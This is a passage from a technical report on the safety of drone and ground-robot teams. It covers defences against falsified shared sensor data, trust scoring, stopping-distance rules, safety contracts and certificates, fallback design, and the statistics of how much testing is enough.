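A consensus defence checks whether adding partners' data contradicts what the vehicle detects alone. In *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025), the vehicle divides its partners into two groups and combines each group's data with its own. If a group's result differs too much from the vehicle's own detections, the vehicle divides that group again, until it has isolated the bad partner. Isolating one bad partner among eight takes three rounds of halving.

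In simulated traffic, a vehicle's average precision was 64.1 alone and 81.8 with honest partners. An attack lowered the score to 44.2, and the CP-uniGuard defence restored it to 80.4. On recordings of real traffic, CP-uniGuard raised the score under attack from 36.6 to 58.3, close to the 59.4 achieved with no attack.

These results don't show that the method would catch a single false report. An earlier consensus method, ROBOSAC, also did well in the same simulated traffic, scoring 77.9. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, it rejected fewer than 6% of attackers that changed only one to three objects. A few wrong objects hardly change the overall agreement between two sets of detections.

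For object detection, CP-uniGuard's agreement score covers only the objects that the vehicle detected by itself. This helps an air-ground team because reporting drop-offs that the ground robot can't see doesn't lower the drone's score. However, reporting false objects in those places doesn't lower it either. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated false reports in a vehicle's blind spot may escape the check.

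They also warn that a vehicle with failing sensors may reject partners that are reporting correctly. If mud covered the ground robot's scanner, for example, the robot might reject the drone's data when it needed that data most.

### Whether falsified data leads to unsafe driving

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) examines how falsified shared data affects driving decisions. In simulated and recorded traffic, the falsified data triggered dangerous behaviour, such as unnecessary hard braking, in up to half of the scenarios. The best existing defence detected 11% of the falsified data, while a new check focused on safety-critical objects detected 80%.

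These results come from road vehicles, so the rates may not apply to a slow robot on rubble. They still support SABER's approach of checking important objects individually, and they show that a partner can pass the usual checks while sending data that makes the relying vehicle unsafe.

### Disagreements between two vehicles

Three honest vehicles can outvote a faulty one, but if there are only two vehicles and they disagree, there is no majority. In the worked example, the track's trust would have fallen to 0.40 instead of 0.49 if a second drone with a trust of 0.80 had also reported no drop. Liu and colleagues accept that conflicting reports can remain ambiguous when there is only one honest observer.

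A designer can break the tie by giving one vehicle a higher starting score. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest this when there is good reason to trust a vehicle, but warn that a wrong starting score can seriously weaken fault detection, particularly when few vehicles share a view. In the example team, the drone is better at finding drops and the ground robot is better at finding obstacles under branches, so separate scores for each kind of hazard would make more sense than one score per vehicle.

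Outside evidence can also settle a disagreement. The drone could photograph the place again from a different angle, or the software could check a site plan. The team could put test objects at surveyed positions along the route and see whether the drone reports them. This test would reveal a dirty lens or a misaligned camera, but an attacker who knew about the test objects could report them correctly and falsify everything else.

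Agreement between the vehicles can also be misleading. If both use the same detector and mistake a shadow for a drop, each confirms the other's false detection and both trust scores rise. If both miss a real drop, neither creates a track, so there is no evidence of the error. A high trust score is therefore not evidence of a low joint miss rate.

### Places that only the drone can see

The drone is most useful where the ground robot can't see, but the robot has no observations of its own there to check the drone's reports against. At any moment, the example robot can check only the nearest metre of the 60 m the drone has scouted.

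Hallyburton and Pajic propose sending a trusted vehicle to investigate doubtful reports. If there is only one drone, the ground robot would have to investigate, approaching slowly enough to stop within its own sensing range. They also suggest comparing what a vehicle sees with what other vehicles predicted it would see. Drops don't move, so the software only needs to save the drone's reports and compare them with what the ground robot later observes.

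The ground robot can make this comparison only when it reaches the ground the drone has mapped. If the drone's lens fogs over just after it has scouted 60 m ahead, the robot drives for about 40 seconds before it reaches the first ground mapped through the fogged lens. By then, the drone may have mapped another 60 m with the same fault. Scouting a shorter distance ahead would reveal the fault sooner but leave the robot less time to replan.

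### A good record in different conditions

A trust score summarises past behaviour and may respond slowly when conditions change. Suppose the drone starts with $\alpha=\beta=1$ and makes 100 correct reports, each adding 1 to $\alpha$. Its trust score is then 0.99. If fog then makes every report wrong, the score falls to 0.5 only after 100 detected errors.

Fading speeds this up. If both parameters move 10% of the way back to their starting values before each update, a long run of correct reports gives a score of 0.92, and seven detected errors bring it below 0.5. But fading also raises a distrusted drone's score back towards its starting value when nobody can check the drone's reports, even if the fault is still there.

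Neither version warns the ground robot before the first error. A designer could keep separate scores for clear air, fog and dust, or reset the score when a sensor detects a change in the weather. The score should reset to a low value if the team has never tested the drone in those conditions.

### Honest disagreements

Branches and low banks can cause two vehicles to give conflicting reports about the same hole on every pass, even when both accurately report what they sense. The software can misclassify this as a partner repeatedly leaving out an object.

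Even vehicles with similar viewpoints cause many false alarms. In Liu and colleagues' late-fusion tests, MATE flagged about 22% of vehicles before any attack began. SABER flagged 1.5% or fewer, partly because it focuses on persistent errors about nearby objects. This focus helps less in an air-ground team, where robots that are working correctly can also disagree persistently about nearby objects.

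A better model of what each vehicle can detect would remove some of these false alarms. An assessor can measure how many remain by running the team, without faults in either vehicle, over ground with branches, banks and leaf cover, and counting how often the software flags either one.

### Planning with a suspect partner

Software that must classify every partner as good or bad will often have to decide on too little evidence. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) describes software that instead labels each vehicle cooperative, suspect or adversarial. The planner keeps using suspect vehicles while evidence builds up, and removes adversarial ones.

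The software assesses whether a vehicle's reported position is reliable and whether the vehicle completes the tasks it accepts. It labels a vehicle adversarial if there is strong negative evidence on either count, and cooperative only if there is good evidence on both. A vehicle that falsifies its position only slightly may pass the position check but still be detected because it fails to complete its tasks.

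Francos and colleagues tested how compromised vehicles affect planning in a simulated fleet that collects and delivers passengers in San Francisco. The planner compares possible assignments by simulating what would happen after each one. If a compromised vehicle is still in the fleet, these simulations include work that it won't do, so the planner can do worse than a simpler method that doesn't look ahead. When the vehicles detected as compromised were removed, the planner again did better than the simpler method.

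An air-ground team could use the same structure, with "the ground was clear when the robot arrived" in place of "the passenger was collected". The published settings would be far too slow, however, because one wrong "area clear" message could destroy the ground robot. Task evidence starts at $\alpha=\beta=1$, each success or failure has a weight of 0.25, and the adversarial label requires a score of 0.1 or less. A vehicle with no successes would need 32 failures to receive that label, which a passenger service can survive when the failures are missed pickups.

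Removing a vehicle also matters more in a small team. The San Francisco fleet had 35 cooperative vehicles and could do without one that the software had wrongly removed. Francos and colleagues make removal permanent. If the example team did that after a false alarm, the ground robot would have to finish the mission without a drone. The suspect label is therefore more useful in a two-vehicle team, since the ground robot can slow down and check the drone's reports itself before rejecting them altogether.

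An assessor can test the labels by injecting faults into the drone's reports. One test is to delete a single drop from the reports, on a test site where the ground robot drives slowly enough to find the drop safely. This shows whether one serious error is enough for the drone to be labeled suspect. Another test is to shift every reported drop by 2 m, which shows whether the software detects a constant error. In both tests, the useful measurement is how far the ground robot drives on the drone's data before the label changes.

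## Setting what each vehicle may do without its partner

Once the ground robot has flagged the drone as suspect, it needs a way to drive or stop without the drone. Designers have to choose these fallbacks before the mission, because a robot that has just lost its view of the ground ahead may have only a metre or two to respond.

### The stopping-distance rule

A vehicle can avoid a stationary hazard without its partner if it can stop within the distance that its own sensors check. For a vehicle that moves at speed $v$, takes time $t_r$ to react, brakes at $a$ and detects the hazard from a distance $d$, the rule is

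$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

At 1.5 m/s, the example robot needs 1.31 m but sees a drop only from 1 m, so it depends on the drone. The highest speed that satisfies the rule is

$$v = -a t_r + \sqrt{(a t_r)^2 + 2ad} = -1 + \sqrt{5} \approx 1.24 \text{ m/s}$$

At that speed, a 1 km route takes 13.5 minutes instead of 11.1. Driving at 1 m/s leaves a quarter of a metre to spare but takes 16.7 minutes. In a radioactive building, the extra time increases the dose the robot receives.

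The limit also changes with the conditions. On a 5° downhill slope, gravity cancels about 0.86 m/s² of the braking, and the limit falls to 1.05 m/s. On downhill slopes steeper than about 12°, these brakes couldn't stop the robot.

Reaction time can also vary, because many laser scanners report an object only after several scans agree. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an introduction to a kind of safety certificate described below, gives typical values of 30 or 40 ms per scan, 2 to 16 scans and 35 ms of processing. Sixteen scans of 40 ms plus processing take 0.675 s, which would lower the example robot's speed limit on level ground to 1.06 m/s.

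The rule assumes the sensors detect the drop. If the ground robot's sensors miss 10% of drops, a robot driving slowly without the drone has an 88% chance of missing at least one drop in 20, compared with 64% if it relies on the drone alone. Slowing down helps most when the robot also keeps using the drone's map.

When the ground robot drives without the drone, $d$ should be the distance at which it detects nearly every drop. If that distance were 0.5 m, the speed limit would be 0.73 m/s, and the robot would take 23 minutes to drive a kilometre.

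### Contracts between vehicles

An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it must deliver while those assumptions hold. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, show why both parts matter with a simulated warehouse robot. Its perception software locates people accurately only while the robot turns slowly, because a fast turn misaligns the camera image and the laser scan. A driving controller can meet its own specification and still turn too fast for the perception software. Tests that replace the perception software with a perfect stand-in would not reveal the problem.

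To prevent this, Damera and colleagues calculate the missing component's contract from the others. Suppose the whole team's contract has assumption $A_T$ and guarantee $G_T$, and the drone's has $A_D$ and $G_D$. The ground robot's contract is then

$$\text{assume } A_T \text{ and } G_D, \qquad \text{guarantee } G_T \text{ and } A_D$$

In the example team, $G_T$ is that the ground robot never drives over an edge, and $G_D$ is that the drone reports every edge to within 2.1 m. $A_D$ is the condition the drone needs to do this, that the position fix it receives is accurate to 0.5 m and 1.5°. The ground robot must therefore avoid edges and also keep the drone's position fix that accurate. An engineer writing the ground robot's requirements by hand might easily leave out the second requirement.

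Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, add a time limit and a required probability of success to each contract. Small failure rates accumulate across contracts. If a mission needs 20 independent contracts to succeed, and each succeeds 99% of the time, the mission succeeds 82% of the time.

The tests used simulated grids, including one where chess pieces press plates to open gates. The theory requires that a vehicle with no current task can idle without disturbing the others. Chess pieces that can share a square do this easily, but a low-flying drone may not, because it raises dust.

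In the contracts that Damera and colleagues use, a component has no obligations once its assumption has failed. If the drone misses a drop, $G_D$ is false, so the ground robot could drive over the edge without breaking its contract. The robot team therefore also needs weaker guarantees that still hold when the stronger ones lapse.

### Conditional safety certificates

Schneider and Trapp developed *conditional safety certificates* (ConSerts) for systems that must work with partners their designers never tested them with. Each vehicle carries a certificate that lists several guarantees and the conditions for each. The conditions can be *demands* on other vehicles or *runtime evidence* that the vehicle gathers itself. Software combines the conditions with AND and OR gates to work out which guarantees currently hold.

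According to *Digital Dependability Identities* (2021), safety experts or authorised bodies should issue ConSerts after a strict manual check of the safety argument, as they do with ordinary certificates. The vehicles evaluate the conditions in the ConSerts during operation but don't add new ones.

A certificate for the example ground robot could have three levels:

| Guarantee | Demands on the drone | Evidence from the ground robot |
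|---|---|---|
| Drives safely at up to 1.5 m/s | Has scouted at least 4.5 m ahead; reports edges to within 2.1 m; misses few enough drops on this terrain | Brakes and scanner work; position fix is accurate to 0.5 m and 1.5°; ground is nearly level |
| Drives safely at up to 1 m/s | None | Brakes and scanner work; scanner detects nearly all drops from 1 m; slope is under 5° |
| Stops and stays stopped | None | None (default) |

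The 4.5 m leaves room to slow down before the scouted ground ends. The robot travels 1.06 m while it reacts and slows to 1 m/s. It needs another 1 m so that its own sensors can inspect the first unscouted ground, 2.1 m to allow for errors in the map, and 0.3 m for the distance it travels between certificate checks if the software runs them five times a second.

At a 5% miss rate, an expert should refuse to issue the first guarantee for a route with 20 drops. If the robot's sensors miss 10% of drops, the second guarantee would fail too. Writing the certificate shows that neither driving mode is ready for this route, which a certificate without the miss rates would hide.

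Before a mission, the software checks that the vehicles' certificates fit together. If the ground robot's certificate demands edge positions accurate to within 2.1 m, a drone that guarantees 1.5 m is acceptable but one that guarantees 3 m isn't. Fraunhofer IESE requires the demands to form a graph without loops, so a vehicle can join only when another has already met its demands. The example team's loop of maps and position fixes would fail this check because neither vehicle could join first. An outside position source, such as surveyed markers, would also solve this problem.

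A guarantee that nobody is nearby needs an expiry time, because someone may approach. In Fraunhofer IESE's worked example, a robot arm may move only if sensors guarantee that nobody can reach it before it stops. People approach at up to 1.6 m/s. If the example drone reports that nobody is within 10 m of the ground robot, and the report takes 1 s to arrive, the guarantee holds for another $10/1.6 - 1 = 5.25$ s. The robot needs 1.25 s to stop from full speed, so it must start braking within 4 s unless it receives a new report.

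### ConSerts on three search drones

*Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes how SESAME, a research project funded by the European Union, used ConSerts on a team of three search-and-rescue drones. Each drone's certificate determined whether the drone could continue its mission, hold its position, return or land, depending on how accurately its position was known and how reliable its battery, motors and radio were. If no other guarantee held, the drone made an emergency landing. A certificate for the whole mission then determined whether the remaining drones could take over its work.

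In one test, a drone's battery overheated and its charge fell from 80% to 40% after 250 seconds. Without the SESAME software, the drone returned to base for a new battery. With it, the drone finished its mission at about 510 seconds, and availability was 91% instead of 80%.

This gain in work done came with more risk. The drone kept flying until its estimated probability of failure reached 0.9. A ground robot that relied on this drone would need a warning far earlier, so the drone's certificate should set a separate, much stricter limit for supplying maps to others.

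In another test, false messages pushed a drone off course. The software detected the attack, and a second drone located the first and helped it land without satellite positioning. This fallback works only if the helper's observations are accurate, so an assessor should add a row for it to the dependence table. SESAME's tests did not include a ground robot.

### Switching to a simpler controller

*Runtime assurance* lets a vehicle use complex software that nobody can fully verify. A simple, trusted controller stands by, and a monitor switches to it when the complex controller is about to make the vehicle unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) introduces the approach and cites a 2021 ASTM International standard for aircraft.

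*SOTER* (2018) describes a version tested in simulation and on real drones. In its case study, the drone must never hit an obstacle or crash because of a low battery. The monitor works out which states the drone could reach before the next check and switches away from the complex software if any of them would be unsafe. It can return control to that software once the drone is safe again.

The monitor must switch while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. If it checks every $T$ seconds, the danger may arise just after a check, so the ground robot must be at least this far from the edge at each check:

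$$v\,(T + t_r) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 1.5 m/s with a check every 0.2 s, this is 1.61 m. If the complex controller could speed up between checks, the calculation would have to use the higher speed.

This design is harder to apply when two vehicles share data. The trusted controller must not use the drone's map, because if the drone missed a drop, both controllers would then have the same error. Also, if the ground robot suddenly rejects the drone's report that the ground is clear, it may already be too close to an unreported drop to stop in time. The only complete protection is a speed that satisfies the stopping-distance rule.

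### COSAFE

Two vehicles with good individual fallbacks can still interfere with each other. *COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for automated cars. Each car sends its position, planned path and sensor features to a roadside computer. The computer predicts the next three seconds and checks for four hazards: a collision, a missed stop signal, a car stopped for no good reason, and a deadlock in which each car is waiting for another.

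COSAFE overrides only the cars it classifies as unsafe. It generates several possible paths for each and searches for a combination without conflicts. When two paths cross, it gives one car priority and stores that choice so that priority doesn't keep switching between them. If no combination works, all the unsafe cars brake.

Wang and colleagues tested seven driving systems on 46 simulated routes, each with two to eight automated cars and other traffic. COSAFE reduced safety violations by 88% on average, with 92% fewer collisions and 68% fewer deadlocks. They also tested ARGUS, which protects each car separately, with three of the systems.

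| Driving system | Collisions: unprotected | ARGUS | COSAFE | Deadlocks: unprotected | ARGUS | COSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 21 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| UniAD | 142 | 25 | 12 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| VAD | 133 | 26 | 6 | 1 | 16 | 5 |

ARGUS prevented most collisions but caused more deadlocks in all three systems, because cars gave way without agreeing which should go first. In another test, COSAFE chose each unsafe car's path separately instead of jointly. With TCP, collisions rose to 82, nearly four times as many as with no protection, even though the software had the same information about the traffic.

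COSAFE took about 80 ms per intervention. Delaying its messages by 500 ms raised TCP's collisions from 2 to 6, and losing 30% of messages raised them to 3, both still well below 21. But a car that receives no message continues with its own plan. In an air-ground team, a ground robot that depends on the drone should instead slow down or stop when messages cease.

The COSAFE results come from simulated road cars with a fixed computer beside the road. They don't cover sensor faults, which are a main concern for a robot that relies on a drone. They are still good evidence that a team should design and test its fallbacks together.

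### When stopping is dangerous

For road vehicles, the usual fallback is a *minimal risk condition*, which the CCAM Taxonomy's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) defines as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that this fallback assumes less motion means less risk. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a vehicle must consider its surroundings to minimise risk, and that stopping alone may not make the risk acceptable.

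Stopping can be dangerous at hazardous sites. A robot that stops near a fire may burn, and one that stops on loose rubble may slide. In a radioactive area, the robot's total dose keeps rising while it waits. Suppose its electronics fail after 100 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) and it stops where it receives 20 gray an hour. It will fail after five hours, possibly blocking the only corridor. At the same dose rate, driving 200 m back out at 1 m/s would add only about 1.1 gray.

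In such places, a better fallback may be for the robot to retreat along its tracks, since that ground has already supported its weight. The robot must be able to follow its tracks without the drone's map, and the ground may have weakened since it passed. Reversing can also help with deadlocks. Wang and colleagues attribute many of COSAFE's remaining deadlocks to cars that were too close together for any forward path to work.

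A drone cannot simply stop, because hovering uses up its battery and landing requires clear ground. If it gets its position from the ground robot, it starts to drift when those position fixes stop. Suppose a drone in a tunnel has 2 m of clearance and drifts at up to 0.2 m/s. It could drift through that clearance in 10 s, so if it descends at 0.5 m/s, it must stay within 5 m of the ground to land in time.

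The team also needs rules for leaving the fallback. *Automated vehicles* (2026) finds that regulations require automated cars to reach a safe stop, but give no details on how to resume driving afterwards. In the example team, if the robot stopped because dust had covered the drone's lens, the return of radio contact should not be enough to restart full-speed driving. The rules should state who can authorise the restart and what they must check.

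### Fallbacks that conflict

Fallbacks can cause deadlocks too. If the ground robot stops until the drone confirms the route, and the drone hovers until the ground robot sends its next goal, one lost message can leave both waiting until the drone's battery runs low. A monitor could detect this as COSAFE does, by looking for a cycle of vehicles that are each waiting for the next.

Time limits end the waiting, but if each vehicle responds to lost contact by going to the other's last known position, they may swap places without meeting. One vehicle should stay where it is while the other searches. In the open, the drone is the natural choice to search, but in a tunnel where it needs the ground robot's position fixes, it should land and wait for the ground robot to reach it.

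Fallback maneuvers can also require the same space. In *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles*, Coll-Perales, Schulte-Tigges and colleagues (2021) warn that risks grow when several cars hand control back to drivers or make emergency stops in the same area at similar times. They propose that roadside equipment spread these events out and tell each car where it can stop safely. An air-ground team could likewise keep the drone's emergency landing areas away from the ground robot's retreat path.

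If the ground robot has four modes (full speed, reduced speed, stop and retreat) and the drone has four (continue, hover, return and land), there are only 16 combinations. An assessor can produce each one by injecting faults and check that the vehicles neither collide nor wait forever.

### False alarms

Operators have a reason to switch off a monitor that often stops the robot unnecessarily. In Wang and colleagues' tests, about one in six of COSAFE's interventions was unnecessary, compared with more than one in three for ARGUS with TCP.

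A monitor that runs five checks a second averages 1.8 false alarms an hour even if only 1 check in 10,000 gives a false alarm. The monitors that Fraunhofer IESE describes reduce false alarms by taking a majority vote over recent readings. With three readings and independent errors, false alarms would nearly disappear, but the monitor would take one more check to respond to a real fault, which adds 0.3 m to the stopping distance at 1.5 m/s. Voting doesn't help if mud on a sensor makes every reading wrong.

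Designers can also make false alarms less disruptive. If an alarm slows the robot to 1 m/s for 30 seconds, the mission loses only 10 seconds, whereas a full stop may require an operator to inspect the site and restart the robot. Slowing down is a suitable first response only if the robot can detect the hazard and stop by itself at that speed.

During trials, an assessor should count false alarms and record every time an operator overrides or disables a monitor. If operators regularly switch a monitor off, results obtained with it on don't show how the team will work in practice.

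## Deciding how much testing is enough

How much testing a robot team needs depends on how low an accident rate it has to demonstrate. Twenty accident-free missions are limited evidence of safety, because a team that has an accident on 14% of its missions would still complete 20 in a row without one about 5% of the time. The test conditions matter too, since a thousand runs with a drone that reports every drop don't show how the ground robot copes when the drone misses one.

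### The test sequence

Cheap tests usually come first because they find faults that would waste an expensive test or make it dangerous. Technology Innovation Institute's *A Testing Framework for E2E Zero Trust, Secure, Resilient, and Safe Autonomous System Platform* describes this sequence for drone fleets. Engineers test each component alone, then the complete software in a simulated world, then the real hardware connected to the simulation (*hardware in the loop*). They then fly the drones indoors, next in a netted outdoor cage and finally in the open, with a safety pilot ready to take over.

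The table adapts this sequence to an air-ground team and adds replay of recorded data and supervised use.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | How often the drone's software misses or misplaces known drops | What the vehicles would have observed on a different route |
| Simulation with fault injection | How the ground robot responds to thousands of wrong reports | How often real reports are wrong |
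| Hardware in the loop | The effect of real radio delays and overloaded computers | The effect of real leaves, dust and mud |
| Mock site | The whole chain from the drone's camera to the ground robot's brakes | Rare failures, and conditions the site lacks |
| Supervised use | How the team performs at the real site | What would have happened without the supervisor |

If updated software sends the ground robot left where the recorded robot went right, the recording doesn't show what the robot would have met. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same difficulty with a monitor that makes a car brake. A safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the reconstruction is only as accurate as their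 model. Supervised use also requires this kind of reconstruction. Each time a supervisor stops the ground robot, the team should work out from the logs whether it would have gone over an edge, and count a failure if so.

Simulators designed for drones and ground robots together are fairly new. Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) built one in *AirSimAG* because existing platforms mostly modelled single vehicles, and *HERCULES* (2026) describes another for large outdoor sites. The Technology Innovation Institute warns that messages arrive instantly in its software-only simulation, so realistic delays first appear in hardware-in-the-loop testing.

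Its indoor laboratory uses motion-capture cameras instead of satellite coordinates to give the drones their positions. If the example team did this, the drone would no longer depend on the ground robot's position fixes, and the test would hide any errors in those fixes. The team should use such cameras only to measure where the vehicles really are.

### A fault-injection plan

The dependence table shows which reports to corrupt. This plan for the example team has a mild and a severe version of six faults.

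| Fault | Mild | Severe | Response to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading offset | 1.5° | 6°, which moves a drop 60 m away by about 6 m | Robot keeps enough clearance, or detects the mismatch |
| Delay | 1 s | 45 s, longer than the 39 s available | Robot slows before it reaches unscouted ground |
| Dropped messages | 1% of drop reports | All messages for 45 s | Robot waits for "area clear" |
| Missed hazard | One drop deleted | Every leaf-covered drop deleted | Robot detects the drop itself and stops |
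| False "clear" | One unscouted cell | A 60 m unscouted stretch | Robot finds no matching observation and slows |
| Stale map | One minute old | Older than a recent collapse | Robot rejects the map |

Tests should include some faults that are obvious to the software and some that are hidden from it. *BT-Agent* (2026) describes tests of robot decision-making software in which some failed actions return an error, while others return "success" even though the robot has not finished. A radio outage that the robot can detect tests its fallback, and an old map with a new timestamp tests whether the robot checks the map's contents at all.

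Where testers inject a fault matters too, because altering messages between the vehicles tests only the ground robot, while smearing mud on the drone's lens also tests whether the drone notices its own fault.

An assessor can also raise the rate of a fault in steps to find the rate at which the team begins to fail. *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani, 2025) does this with small drones that locate each other by camera, and relates the loss of stability to how often an attack on the drones' perception succeeds.

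Testing needs enough runs with each type of fault to estimate how often the robots fail after it. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) reports 20 runs per scenario with four robots, message delays of 50 to 500 ms and, in some scenarios, a 30% chance of a motor fault. Each of those scenarios would have about six runs with a motor fault. Even if all six succeeded, the real failure rate after such a fault could be as high as 39%. Experiments this small can compare designs and expose bugs, but they can't establish that failures are rare.

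### Testing faults in combination

If the robot waits for "area clear" before driving in, a late drop report or a false "clear" does no harm on its own. If both faults occur, the robot drives in without a warning.

Six faults that are each on or off give $2^6 = 64$ combinations. One fault-free run, six runs with single faults and 15 with pairs would make 22. *Pairwise testing* needs fewer runs because each run contains several faults. The tester chooses the runs so that, for any two faults, at least one run has both, one has neither, and one has each without the other. Six runs are enough:

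| Run | Heading offset | Delay | Dropped messages | Missed hazard | False "clear" | Stale map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | on | on | on | – | – | – |
| 3 | on | on | – | on | – | on |
| 4 | on | – | on | – | on | on |
| 5 | – | on | – | on | on | on |
| 6 | – | – | on | on | on | – |

With three settings per fault (none, mild and severe), there are 729 combinations, and 12 runs can cover every pair of settings.

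Pairwise testing saves runs, but if run 3 ends in an accident, the team has to repeat it with fewer faults to find the cause. The plan can also miss an accident that happens only when three particular faults occur together. One fault can also hide another. For example, if the drone never reports a drop, the run can't test what happens when it reports that drop in the wrong place. The tester should therefore apply such faults to different drops along the same route. A simulator can run all 64 combinations many times, so pairwise testing is most useful at the mock site, where each run may take an hour to set up.

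### Partner on, partner off, partner wrong

An assessor can measure the drone's benefit by comparing a run by the team with a run by the ground robot alone. Samineni and colleagues made this comparison in simulation, but their drone made no mapping errors. To measure harm, the assessor needs a third run in which the drone's reports are wrong. All three runs should use the same route, hazards and weather.

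The harm is the difference in team performance between "partner wrong" and "partner off". The difference between "partner wrong" and "partner on" also includes lost benefit, because a team that loses its drone does worse than one with a good drone.

The table does this for two versions of the example ground robot. One drives at 1.5 m/s wherever the drone reports clear ground and at 1 m/s without the drone. The other always drives at 1 m/s, so it can stop for drops that its own sensors detect. In the "wrong" runs, the tester deletes every drop report but leaves the "area clear" messages. The figures are accidents per drop encountered and use the miss rates from the leaf-covered example.

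| | Full speed on "clear" ground | Always 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Partner on | 5% | 3.4% |
| Partner off | 10% | 10% |
| Partner wrong | 100% | 10% |
| Benefit (off minus on) | 5 points | 6.6 points |
| Harm (wrong minus off) | 90 points | 0 points |

Comparing only the "on" and "off" runs would make the two designs look similar. The third run shows that a failed drone is disastrous for the faster robot but doesn't increase the slower robot's accidents per drop. The faster robot would have fewer accidents per drop without the drone if the drone fails in this way on more than about 5% of drops, which is $(10-5)/(100-5)$. A partner that gives wrong information can also lead the robot onto ground with more drops, so the assessor should count accidents per run as well.

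Averages can hide harm even in tests without injected faults. Suppose the robot has accidents on 12 of 100 routes when it works alone, and on 4 of the same 100 routes when it works with the drone. The drone may have prevented 10 accidents and caused 2. The assessor can find those 2 by comparing the results route by route.

"Partner off" must mean that none of the drone's data reaches the ground robot. In Farrell, Li and Christensen's *GLIDE* (2025), two drones guide a self-driving golf cart in search and rescue. The drones can also add detections to the map that the cart uses for emergency braking, so switching off only the route guidance would leave the cart partly dependent on them.

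### What failure-free trials show

If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the number of trials needed to rule out a rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Equivalently, after $n$ trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. In the table, a trial is one encounter with a drop, and each run has 20 drops.

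| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free encounters | Runs | Chance of a failure per run at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 598 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,498 | 0.2% |

If each run is 1 km long, the runs in the last row take about 277 hours of driving at 1.5 m/s, not counting battery changes or repairs.

Poor performance shows up much sooner. With a 5% miss rate, the example drone has a 95% chance of missing at least one drop in the first 59. But a good team can easily fail a strict test. A team with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 55% chance of completing 598 encounters without a failure. If it fails once, it needs about 950 encounters in total to support the same 0.5% claim. Testers should fix these rules in advance, because if they restart the count after every failure, the team will eventually pass by luck.

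Published demonstrations are often far smaller. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, report that a Tesla passed all ten cases they gave it on a test track. Passing ten random trials would rule out only failure rates above 26%. The team chose these ten to cover several levels of risk, not at random, and presents them as a demonstration of the method.

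### Trials that resemble each other

The formula assumes that encounters are independent, but 20 drops on one dry afternoon share the same light, ground and camera settings. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials in each run and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With $m = 20$ and $\rho = 0.3$, 598 encounters count as about 89 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.5% to 3.4%. A test without failures cannot be used to estimate $\rho$, so the assessor has to take it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

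Suppose the drone fails only when leaves cover the ground, which happens on one day in ten. Ten days of testing have a 35% chance of including no such day, however many drops the robot meets. The team would have to test on 29 days to have a 95% chance of including one, so it would be much quicker to cover some of the drops with leaves.

According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlation between tests can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) show that a long run of successes can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. In one example, the assessor starts out 75% confident that software fails on no more than 1 in 100,000 demands and wants to claim a rate of no more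 than 1 in 10,000. If the assessor suspects that the tests resemble each other, confidence in that claim first rises and then falls as successful tests accumulate.

This happens because even good software should fail occasionally in a long enough test. A perfect record then starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that nobody is detecting the failures. The example team can guard against this by deleting a few drop reports without telling the people who score the runs. If the scorers record no failures, the scoring is at fault.

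### Using evidence from before the trial

Few projects can run 30,000 encounters, but an assessor often has other evidence, such as earlier tests of the sensors. *Bayesian inference* combines this evidence with the trial results. Before the trial, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the *prior*, and the assessor updates them with the results. A complete prior is hard to justify, and when the trial produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's shape.

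With *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor makes only a few statements about the failure rate and uses the least favourable prior that agrees with them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. Suppose the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than a target $\epsilon$, and wants to claim a less strict limit $p$. After $n$ failure-free trials, the lowest confidence consistent with this is

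$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The worst case is that a good system only just meets its target, while a bad one is only just over the limit and therefore hard to detect. With $\epsilon$ at 1 in 10,000 and $p$ at 1 in 1,000, reaching 95% confidence takes:

| Prior confidence in the target | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
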